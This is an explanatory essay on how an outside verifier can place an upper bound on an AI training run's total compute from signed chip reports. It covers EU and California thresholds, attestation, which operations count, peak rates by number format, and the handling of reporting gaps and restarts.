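# Bounding the total compute of an AI training run when the set of attesting chips changes

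## The problem: counting a run's operations from chips that come and go

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to produce an AI model. The European Union and California both use it to decide which models carry extra legal duties, and several proposed treaties would use it to limit what anyone may train. Each rule sets a threshold. The developer, the party that trains the model, calculates its own total and decides whether it exceeds the threshold. Someone else then has to decide whether to believe the developer's calculation.

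Suppose an outside verifier without free access to the data centre wants to know the total number of operations in a training run, or at least an upper bound on it. The verifier receives signed messages from the chips (AI accelerators such as GPUs), each a claim that a particular chip belonged to a particular training run at a particular time. A training run here means the whole sequence of jobs, including restarts, that produces one model's trained weights. For a large model, this can involve thousands of chips over weeks or months. In that time, chips fail and technicians replace them. The job crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The developer moves a few hundred chips to another project and later moves them back. Some chips stop sending messages for an hour, and the verifier can't tell from outside whether a silent chip is dead or computing at full speed without reporting.

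No known system handles the whole process of bounding a run's total compute when the set of attesting chips changes. The pieces exist separately in regulators' guidance on estimating compute, research on verifying AI agreements, and published records of chip failures. Combining them mostly requires careful bookkeeping.

### Why the rules count operations

An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication in floating point, the usual computer format for numbers that are not whole. FLOP/s is a rate, in operations per second.

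Regulators care about the total because it roughly tracks what a model can do. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves along a power law as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). By their figures, the compute used in the largest runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade, and GPT-4 took about a million times as much as the first GPT model of 2018. Compute is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because anyone can copy those, while chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of how hardware can help regulators, adds that big runs draw enough power to be noticeable and that compute is quantifiable.

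It is still a crude proxy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, and a developer can shift some of the work from training to deployment, which the thresholds don't count. A verifier can't fix these problems by counting better, and its task here is to count a run's operations against a given threshold.

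### Where the lines stand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the count cumulative, adding fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data to the main run.

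These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates enforcement from August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to the Parliament, the EU amended the Act in May 2026 to address implementation problems such as missing standards. The Act also allows the compute threshold to be changed, and Ansari reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

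The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still listed it as current law in mid-November 2026. The same month, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) described the state as still making basic choices about implementation, such as which companies the policy should cover. New York and Illinois have built similar frameworks. From 2027, a California department must report each year on whether the thresholds need changing.

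In both places the figure comes from the developer. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found no independent technical mechanism for checking reported compute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include the number of operations. The state has since created government-credentialed auditors, but Moses notes that developers are not required to submit to an audit.

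A treaty would need more than this, since rival states have little reason to trust each other. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They describe a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state this threshold as a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP/s). They conclude that inspectors would have to verify all the compute above it.

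### The basic product, and where it breaks

The Commission's guidelines give a simple way to get from hardware to operations:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak rate, the most operations per second that one chip can perform. U is utilisation, the operations a chip performs as a share of what it would perform at its peak rate. (Which operations belong in the count, and what a chip's true peak is, both turn out to be harder than they look.)

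Take an invented run on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips that lasts 60 days at 40% utilisation. The guidelines use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as the peak rate of an H100. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so

C = 5,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is just over the EU line.

Now let the number of chips change. Suppose the run starts on 5,000 chips, loses 2,000 of them to another project after 20 days, and gets those back with 1,000 extra for the last ten days:

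| Days | Chips | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 21 to 50 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| 51 to 60 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Whole run | | 250,000 |

The formula no longer has a single N, because the number of chips changes during the run. Using the starting number of chips gives 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, as before, and using the largest number gives 1.23 × 10²⁵. Both wrongly put the run over the threshold. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run's 250,000 chip-days come to 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Averaging the three chip counts gives 9.6 × 10²⁴, which is also wrong because the periods differ in length.

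The Commission's remedy is to apply the formula separately to each period in which the number of chips is constant, and add up the results. That is correct, and for a run with three tidy phases it is all anyone needs. In a run on thousands of chips, though, every failure and every replacement starts a new period. Push the remedy far enough and the periods shrink until it makes more sense to drop N altogether and add up over individual chips:

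C = Σ Lᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

where Lᵢ is the time that chip i spent in the run, Hᵢ its peak rate and Uᵢ its average utilisation over that time. This version copes with chips that join late, leave early or come from different product generations.

The developer can fill in each Lᵢ and Uᵢ from its own logs, but the verifier has only what the chips report. The formula has no term for a chip that sends no reports for two days.

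### How a chip's report earns belief

Attestation lets a device make a signed statement that a distant party can check without trusting the device's owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a general design for it called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS). *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) sets out the roles. An attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In compute counting, the chip is the attester, the outside verifier or a technical body working for it appraises the evidence, and the regulator or treaty organisation is the relying party. The design keeps the developer out of the appraisal because the developer owns the chip and wants a low count.

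Sokolov explains the mechanism for a Trusted Platform Module, a small security component found in many computers. An AI chip with its own key can work similarly. The hardware holds a secret signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. As the machine starts up, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads and folds the hash into a protected register. The register's final value, called the measurement, depends on exactly what loaded and in what order, so altering one component changes it. The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The device signs the nonce and the measurement together and returns the result, called a quote. The verifier accepts the quote if the signature is genuine, the measurement matches the expected value and the nonce is the one it just sent.

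The nonce is needed because signatures do not expire. Without it, a developer could record a passing quote on Monday and send it again on Thursday. Sokolov ran a small experiment on a software emulation of a security module. A fresh quote from an unaltered system passed, a changed measurement produced a mismatch, and an old quote failed against a new nonce. Because the module was emulated, the experiment supports the protocol but does not show how well any real chip protects its key.

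A developer who wants to understate a run's compute can replay an old message that places a chip outside the run, or one that carries an earlier, lower reading. Faking a chip's presence in the run, the usual aim of a replay, would only raise the count.

A fresh quote shows only that the device held its key and was in a certain state at some point between the challenge and the answer. What it did until the next challenge must be inferred. A basic quote also doesn't tie the chip to a training run. Sokolov's experiment included the hash of an outside record in the signed data, which is a standard technique, and a run's identifier could presumably be included the same way. But the identifier comes from software on the developer's machines, so unless the measurement covers that software too, the signature proves only that the chip signed the identifier.

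### What AI chips can sign for today

Ansari treats Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant case because its trusted execution environment (a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with) is on the accelerator itself. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and at startup the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature. The chip also issues attestation reports, which a similar environment on the host's main processor verifies. An H100 can therefore attest to its identity and the firmware it started with.

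The H100 has no comparable way to prove how much work it has done. It does contain counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. Ansari judges them the cheapest basis for a compute meter and the least secure against a developer who wants to cheat. More secure designs exist only as proposals. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years of work by leading chip firms, plus another four years before enough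 of the new chips were in use.

Ansari also wrote that confidential computing on GPUs (Nvidia's name for the protected mode that uses this environment) did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which would rule out any serious training run. This rests on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding the support in its next generation. The claim is best read as describing the H100's generation at the time of that paper, and newer chips may well support such jobs.

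How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to establish. Attesting that a whole cluster ran one particular program requires protection that spans the cluster. Recording which chips were present and when may only require each chip to sign for itself, provided it can do so in the mode the developer uses for training.

### Estimates, bounds and two kinds of report

The Commission asks for an estimate, meaning a best guess with an error attached. A provider may use any method as long as the result is, in its own best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer of the three-phase run above reported 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the report would be acceptable if the true total were anywhere between 6.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵, a range that extends above the threshold. This rule seems reasonable for a cooperative provider, particularly as some providers have to estimate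 before training has finished. It is not much use to a verifier who doubts the provider, because the provider also judges the size of the error.

An upper bound is a figure that the true value cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. It can be far above the true value and still be correct. It can be wrong only if an assumption is false, so people need to be able to see and challenge the assumptions.

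A bound built on chip reports rests on at least three assumptions. The peak rate has to be a real ceiling on the chip's speed. The signatures have to be genuine, which is less certain than it sounds. Ansari recounts a string of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment for ordinary processors. And the verifier's list of chips has to be complete, because signed reports from listed chips don't reveal unlisted ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but by their reading hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

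How tight the bound can be depends mostly on what the reports contain. A membership report is an attested statement that a given chip belonged to the run at a given time. A metered report also gives the number of operations the chip has performed. Something close to a membership report looks feasible with the attestation that chips already have, subject to the problem with labels, but trustworthy metered reports won't be feasible until the meters exist.

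Even with membership reports for all 250,000 chip-days of the example run, the verifier knows N in every period but not U. The 40% figure for U came from the developer. Without independent evidence for a lower value, the only safe assumption is 100%, which gives a bound of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is two and a half times the true total and more than twice the EU threshold, even though the run was below that threshold. Tamper-resistant meters on the same chips would give the true total of 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

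Missing reports therefore raise the bound when the verifier relies on meters, but not when it relies on membership reports alone. If meters cover nine-tenths of the chip-time and the verifier counts the remaining tenth at the peak rate, the bound rises from 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which leaves the developer barely under the threshold. With membership reports alone, a silent chip on the verifier's list adds as much as a reporting one, since both count at the peak rate. Proof that a chip was switched off or doing other work would lower that bound, but more reports of chips working on the run would not.

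## Deciding which operations count and the highest possible rate

The bound of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the example run depends on which of the chips' operations are counted and which peak rate is used. On a current chip, the highest rate in the data sheet is more than twelve times the rate for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

### What belongs in the total

Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) builds on this with a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to those capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret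 the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples, trains on the best 10 and keeps the data private, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. If it merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute that trained those weights counts too.

The Commission also lists compute that providers need not count. They can leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which only diagnose the model. They can also leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in synthetic data generation, which can benefit the model only through what people learn from them. The list also includes generating publicly accessible synthetic data, training a parent model whose outputs teach the new one, and training auxiliary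 models, such as reward models that score the main model's answers. Finally, providers need not count the recomputation of activations, a memory-saving technique that matters a good deal here.

California's SB 53 (2025) covers this in much less detail, with no list of exclusions and no mention of synthetic data, recomputation or failed experiments. However, the state's yearly review of the definition must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under it, which is an argument for counting operations that chips can report.

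Developers would prefer a narrow count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety standards, recommends excluding recomputation and discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable and that the final model does not explicitly include information from discarded versions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that these exclusions create loopholes. It proposes counting everything a project expends, apart from pre-existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, counting all research and development would give a total more than twice as large as counting only final runs.

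A verifier who only wants an upper bound doesn't have to settle most questions about which operations count. Counting operations that the law excludes makes the bound higher than necessary but still true, whereas missing operations that the law includes can make it false. So the register (the list of all chips whose time the verifier must account for) has to include chips that generated private synthetic data or did the fine-tuning, even if they never joined the main run. The verifier can ignore exclusions until the developer provides evidence for them.

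### What the chips execute

Language models learn from text split into small units called tokens. For each token, a forward pass computes the model's prediction and a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. Erben and colleagues estimate that the forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter and the backward pass four. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × P × D operations. The Commission gives the same formula for some large models that use all their parameters on every token. The operations that the training algorithm requires are called model operations.

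The backward pass needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again when the backward pass reaches them. If developers repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or a third more. All eight are hardware operations, and a meter on the chip would count them all because nothing marks a multiplication as a repeat.

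*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a data centre that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The numbers are illustrative, and the gap is fairly large, since a single full recomputation would add only a third. Such a run would be exactly at the EU threshold by the Commission's count, but 50% above it if every executed operation counted.

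The same ambiguity affects utilisation, the U in the Commission's formula. Model FLOP utilisation counts only model operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts everything the chip executes. A run with full recomputation and a model utilisation of 40% has a hardware utilisation of about 53%. The Commission asks for the average percentage of GPU utilisation without specifying which it means. Since it excludes recomputation, it presumably means model utilisation, and a provider who took the percentage from its hardware logs would report too high a figure. Scher and Thiergart point out that hardware utilisation is easier for an outsider to measure, because calculating model utilisation requires knowing how many tokens the run processed.

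It is hard to say how far the two counts diverge in practice. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware with estimates from model size and data for 23 models, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Recomputation could explain some of that difference, but so could an inaccurate estimate of utilisation.

A safe bound starts from all hardware operations and subtracts only the recomputation that the developer can prove. Scher and Thiergart warn that if the verifier takes the developer's word for how much was recomputation, the developer can hide extra training in that amount. In their example, the counts with and without recomputation differ by 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of the EU threshold.

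Even hardware operations need a counting convention. AI chips do much of their arithmetic with fused multiply-adds, instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group compiles its database of models, counts each of these as two operations, as chipmakers usually do when stating performance. A meter that counted each one as a single operation could report half the true total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions other ways to count operations, such as scanning the code the chip executes or estimating from its power use, and each would need the same convention.

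*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a scheme that would get closer to the legal count. The guarantee processor beside each chip attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next processor adds its own work to the receipt and passes it on. Anyone holding the final weights could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the computation they record. Operations that didn't contribute to the final weights would presumably not be counted, because no receipt for them would reach those weights. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a developer could disguise the results of an earlier workload as outside data, which would arrive without a record of the computation behind it.

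### Work lost when a run falls back

A large run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its training state. When a chip fails, the job typically restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses whatever the chips computed after it. A meter would count those lost operations because the chips executed them, but they don't contribute to the final weights.

Neither legal text mentions this case. Under the Commission's general rule, lost work should fall outside the count, since it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. But the Commission also includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the lost steps did update parameters, though only in a version of the model that no longer exists. Its list of exclusions doesn't settle the matter, because recomputing activations to save memory differs from repeating a training step after a crash, and the exclusion for failed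 experiments is about research.

Work lost in a crash is most comparable to discarded synthetic data, which counts because producing it was necessary to get the samples that the provider kept. The lost training steps were not necessary for anything, so the Commission's text probably favours leaving them out. SB 53 favours counting them, because it includes "computing for the original training run", and the lost hours were part of that run on any ordinary reading. A developer may also go back to an older checkpoint on purpose because training has become unstable. That looks more like the discarded branches that the Frontier Model Forum wants to exclude, although SB 53 makes no exception for those either.

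The amounts are usually small. A failure can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it costs half a checkpoint interval. If the run saves every T minutes and fails every M minutes on average, the share of its computing time that it loses is about

T / (2 × M)

as long as T is well below M. Erben and colleagues cite failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3, a large model from Meta. Take a run that computes for 60 days, fails that often and saves every ten minutes (an assumed interval). It has 480 failures and loses five minutes to each, or 40 hours altogether, which is 2.8% of the total.

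Larger clusters fail more often, and the same study gives a failure roughly every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. With ten minutes between checkpoints, the share of work lost would rise to about 17%. A developer would have good reason to save more often, since two-minute intervals would reduce the loss to 3.3%. For Llama 3, Erben and colleagues report an estimate that failures reduced model utilisation by only about 1%.

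As with recomputation, it is safest to leave lost work in the bound and let the developer argue for a deduction, because the developer could easily copy the supposedly lost weights before the restart and keep training them elsewhere.

### The peak rate depends on the number format

A chip has a separate peak rate for each number format it supports. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter formats are less precise, but the chip can process more numbers per second. Erben and colleagues give the usual rule that halving the number of bits doubles the peak rate.

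The step from FP16 to FP8 is much bigger on Rubin, Nvidia's current data-centre chip. The table lists Nvidia's figures for one chip and the time that 1,000 such chips would need to perform 10²⁵ operations if they ran constantly at their peak rate.

| Format | Peak rate (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Compared with FP16 | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4 | 1 | 28.9 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| FP4, dense | 35 | 8.75 | 3.3 |
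| FP4, sparse | 50 | 12.5 | 2.3 |

A verifier who knows only that a Rubin chip belonged to the run can't tell which row applies. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format as a conservative baseline, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. They were considering the narrower case of a GPU that trains one model in FP16 while running another in FP8, where the utilisation figure doesn't separate the two jobs. An outsider, who doesn't know the format of any job, has more reason to follow their advice. On Rubin, this means assuming 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which makes the ceiling 8.75 times as high as it would be for FP16.

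If the verifier used the FP16 rate instead, the supposed upper bound could be less than a third of the true total. At 40% utilisation in FP4, a Rubin chip performs 14 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, three and a half times its FP16 peak. Nvidia lists the FP4 peak of 35 × 10¹⁵ under training, so the verifier cannot assume that FP4 is only for running finished models. Estimates of compute from published papers face a similar problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a medical language model whose paper left out the arithmetic precision and whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix units, which could change the estimate fourfold.

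The Commission's rule that all operations count equally, whatever their precision, makes the choice of format matter more. If an FP4 operation counted as a quarter of an FP16 operation, in proportion to its bit length, Rubin's FP4 peak would count as about 2.2 times its FP16 peak. Under the actual rule, it counts as 8.75 times. The Frontier Model Forum supports equal counting because it regards the number of operations as the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues add that a model trained in 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. That comparison is weak evidence about four-bit training, which the rule also covers.

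The bound on the example run also needs correcting, because it used the H100's FP16 peak and the H100 can run FP8 at about twice that speed. Without evidence of the format, the bound on those 250,000 chip-days is about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 2.1 × 10²⁵. The overestimate is larger on Rubin, where a developer who trained in FP16 at 40% utilisation would face a bound 22 times the true figure. The unknown utilisation contributes a factor of 2.5 and the unknown format a factor of 8.75. An honest developer with new chips would therefore gain more from proving its number format than from proving its utilisation.

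Tamper-resistant meters would remove the problem, but it would come back wherever their reports are missing.

### Sparsity, clock speeds and mixed hardware

The highest rate in Rubin's data sheet, 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, assumes sparsity. In the common form, which Nvidia calls 2:4, software sets two of every four parameters to zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the advertised rate includes them. If Nvidia calculated Rubin's figure this way, the chip executes about 25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with sparsity, fewer than the 35 × 10¹⁵ it executes without it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters, and on that basis the right ceiling is the dense rate of 35 × 10¹⁵. The Commission's annex doesn't discuss sparsity, and a verifier who fears that skipped operations might count would have to use 50 × 10¹⁵ instead.

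Data sheets are inconsistent about whether they list the dense or the sparse rate. For Rubin, Nvidia lists the dense FP16 rate. For its predecessor, the GB300, Nvidia lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16 for a rack of 72 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. This is the sparse rate, which is twice the dense rate. Using the listed rates would therefore make the GB300 look faster than Rubin.

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it can start in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles it runs per second. Clock speed depends on settings, cooling and power. The Blackwell Ultra chips in a GB300 rack have a dense FP4 peak of 15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, while Nvidia's total for the DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, works out to 13.5 × 10¹⁵ each, probably because the power and clock limits differ. A verifier who knows only the chip's name should use the higher figure and check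 that the owner can't set the clock above the speed that the data sheet assumes. Power limits often keep a working chip below its peak, but the verifier can't lower the bound for that reason without evidence that the limit was in force.

SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. On the GB200, the generation before the GB300, Nvidia lists the same rate for eight-bit integers as for FP8. A developer could in principle train in integers on that chip and argue that the EU's threshold did not apply, because the Act states it in floating-point operations. That argument would not work under SB 53. Newer chips have also made integer training unattractive. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives Rubin an eight-bit integer rate of 0.25 × 10¹⁵ per second. Even if the chip could run integer and FP4 operations at full speed simultaneously,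 the integers would add less than 1% to the ceiling.

When a run mixes chip types, the Commission tells providers to average the peak rates, weighted by the number of units of each type. This works if every chip runs for the same time, but it can go wrong when one type replaces another. Suppose 1,000 H100s work for ten days and 1,000 Rubins then take over for 50, all in FP16. The number of chips never changes, so the Commission's remedy of splitting the run whenever that number changes doesn't apply. The average peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which gives a ceiling of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 60 days. Adding up the chips separately gives 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the durations were swapped, the ceiling from the average would be too high. Summing over individual chips avoids these errors, but only if the register records each chip's model. If it doesn't, the verifier has to assume the fastest type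 that could have been there.

The table below shows how each choice changes a bound that counts every operation the chips execute in the run and uses the dense rate for FP16. The factors are calculated from the figures above.

| Choice | Direction | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct recomputation of activations | Down | 0.75 for one full recomputation; 0.67 in Scher and Thiergart's example |
| Deduct work lost to failures, with checkpoints every ten minutes | Down | 0.97 with a failure every three hours; 0.83 with one every 30 minutes |
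| Add private synthetic data | Up | Varies; counting discarded samples makes the generation part ten times larger in the Commission's example |
| Add all research and development | Up | More than 2 |
| Charge FP8 on Rubin | Up | 4.4 |
| Charge dense FP4 on Rubin | Up | 8.75 |
| Charge sparse FP4 on Rubin | Up | 12.5 |
| Charge the faster version of Blackwell Ultra | Up | 1.11 |
| Add integer operations on Rubin, on top of dense FP4 | Up | Less than 1.01 |
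| Average the peak rates when Rubins replace H100s | Either | 0.71 if the Rubins run for 50 of the 60 days; 1.67 if they run for ten |

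## Turning reports into a record of every chip's time

To add up operations chip by chip, the verifier needs to know how long each chip spent in the run. Chips report only at particular moments, so the verifier has to decide what to assume about the time between reports.

### The register

The bound doesn't count any computation done by a chip that is missing from the register. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip. Monitors would count the chips at the few factories able to make them, track them through packaging and shipping, and record each chip's unique ID under its final owner. The directory would have to reflect resales and damage. Inspectors would check it against the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips, and the loss of a large number of chips at once would trigger an investigation.

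For a compute bound, each entry also needs the chip's model, which determines its peak rate, and the dates the owner acquired and gave up the chip.

The safest register for a single run lists every chip the developer controls. That is burdensome for a company that owns a million chips and trains on 5,000, unless it can account for how the other 995,000 spent their time. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this through compute accounting, which adds up all declared and verified uses and subtracts the total from what the chips could have done. The remainder is the most that an undeclared run could have used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests attaching a figure in GPU-hours to each certificate that a cluster issues for its work. A developer that withheld a certificate would then have hours it could not explain.

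The register can be shorter if the run is isolated from the developer's other chips. In a protocol from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the developer declares in advance the IDs of the devices that may exchange data, and the guarantee processors encrypt everything they send so that only those devices can read it. Other chips can't join the run directly, but they could still generate synthetic data or train a checkpoint that someone carries across on a disk, so the verifier also has to check what enters the cluster.

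### Five labels

Each chip on the register gets a timeline covering the whole run, and every moment on it gets exactly one label.

| Label | Evidence needed | Counts towards the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Attested in this run | Valid reports naming the run at both ends, no further apart than the reporting deadline | Yes |
| Attested in other work | Valid reports naming another job at both ends, and proof that the job did not change in between | No |
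| Attested idle | Valid reports of idleness at both ends, and proof that nothing ran in between | No |
| Verifiably removed | An inspector or trusted custodian holds the chip, or has confirmed its destruction | No |
| Gap | None | Yes |

The verifier starts by marking each chip's whole timeline as a gap. It then enters the periods when a custodian held the chip, sorts the valid reports by chip and time, and relabels the time between each pair of neighbouring reports if the pair meets the conditions in the table. Everything else stays a gap. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a lost or forgotten report can never lower the count.

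### What two reports prove about the time between them

Attestation researchers call this the time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that a check gives no information about a device's software before that check or between two checks. Malware can falsify a sensor's readings all month and erase itself when an attestation request arrives. Similarly, a chip could report other work at noon and at one o'clock but spend most of the hour in between on the training run.

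More frequent reports only partly solve the problem, because training software can now change how a job divides its work among chips within seconds. *DynaTrain* (2026) describes a system that reconfigures the training of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two seconds and a 235-billion-parameter model in 4.36 seconds.

The better remedy is a protected record of the last change. In the design of De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, a small hardware component logs when the device's program memory last changed, and the device includes this log in its signed answer. The verifier then learns how long the memory has been unchanged, even if the device sent no reports during that time. One version needs a secure clock, and the other instead requires the device to authenticate the verifier's requests. Both are for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. An AI chip would need to log changes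 of job as well as code, but the H100's attestation reports, as Ansari describes them, cover only its identity and firmware.

The rule in the table is therefore lopsided. If both reports place a chip in the run, the verifier assumes it stayed there. That may be false, but the error can only raise the count. The labels that lower the count require proof that nothing changed. If one report names the run and the next names other work, all the time between them is a gap.

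Suppose the register lists all 6,000 chips in the earlier three-phase run for all 60 days, and chips enter or leave the run 5,000 times after it starts. With hourly reports, the rule adds at most 5,000 chip-hours, or 208 chip-days, which is less than 0.1% of the true total of 250,000 chip-days. With daily reports, it could add 2%. The chips spent 110,000 of their 360,000 chip-days outside the run. Without proof of continuity, their reports of other work and idleness don't show what they did between reports, so the verifier has to count all 110,000 chip-days, which raises the total by 44%.

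Random checks are a less demanding substitute for a complete record. Shavit wants chips to record their memory at random moments, so that a developer can't swap in innocent contents just beforehand. A chip that secretly gave a tenth of its time to the run would pass 24 random checks about 8% of the time, and a thousand such chips would almost certainly not all pass. These figures assume that a chip can't switch jobs when the check arrives. Random checks give a probability rather than a bound, so a verifier who relies on them should state the chance of error with the result.

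### Late reports, duplicates and clocks

A report needs to contain the chip's ID, the job, a sequence number and some proof that it is fresh. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz et al., 2023), the IETF's attestation architecture, lists three ways to show freshness: synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch IDs. *Epoch Markers* (2026), an IETF draft standard, describes a dedicated system, the Epoch Bell, that sends the same time tick to everyone. This would suit a large cluster because 100,000 chips could share one marker and none would need its own trusted clock.

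If the verifier sends a challenge at noon and the answer arrives at four, the answer proves only that the chip was in the reported state at some point in those four hours. A late report that the chip was doing other work therefore can't fill an earlier gap unless it includes a protected record of when the job last changed.

Duplicate reports do no harm, because a timeline counts each hour once no matter how many reports cover it. The verifier should order reports by sequence number rather than arrival time. If two reports show the same chip identity active on two machines at once, someone has probably copied the chip's key, and the verifier has to change every label that lowered the chip's count back to a gap.

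Some schemes rely on the devices' own clocks. *SAFE^d* (2019), a design for networks of small devices, notes that regular heartbeat messages require loosely synchronised, secure clocks in every device. If a clock can be wrong by up to one second, the verifier should shift each boundary on the timeline by one second in whichever direction increases the time counted toward the run. For a chip with 100 boundaries, that adds 100 seconds. If the developer can set the clock freely, the verifier has to use its own record of when messages were sent and arrived.

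Reports also expire. When a chip misses its deadline for a new report, the gap begins at its last valid one, because there is no evidence of how long the chip stayed in the run after that. Reports can become unreliable later, for example if researchers break the firmware that produced them. The verifier then has to relabel every period that relied on that firmware's reports.

### Restarts, replacements and disappearances

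After a crash, the cluster's scheduler may restart every chip under a new job number. A verifier who treated each job as a separate run would find dozens of small runs, all below the threshold. Shavit considers a developer who does this deliberately, reporting one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last ended. The proposed defence is to require every new run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can check them. A job that starts from any other weights must name the checkpoint it loaded, and the checkpoint's hash links that job to the one that saved it. The chips' permanent IDs link their timelines from before and after the restart.

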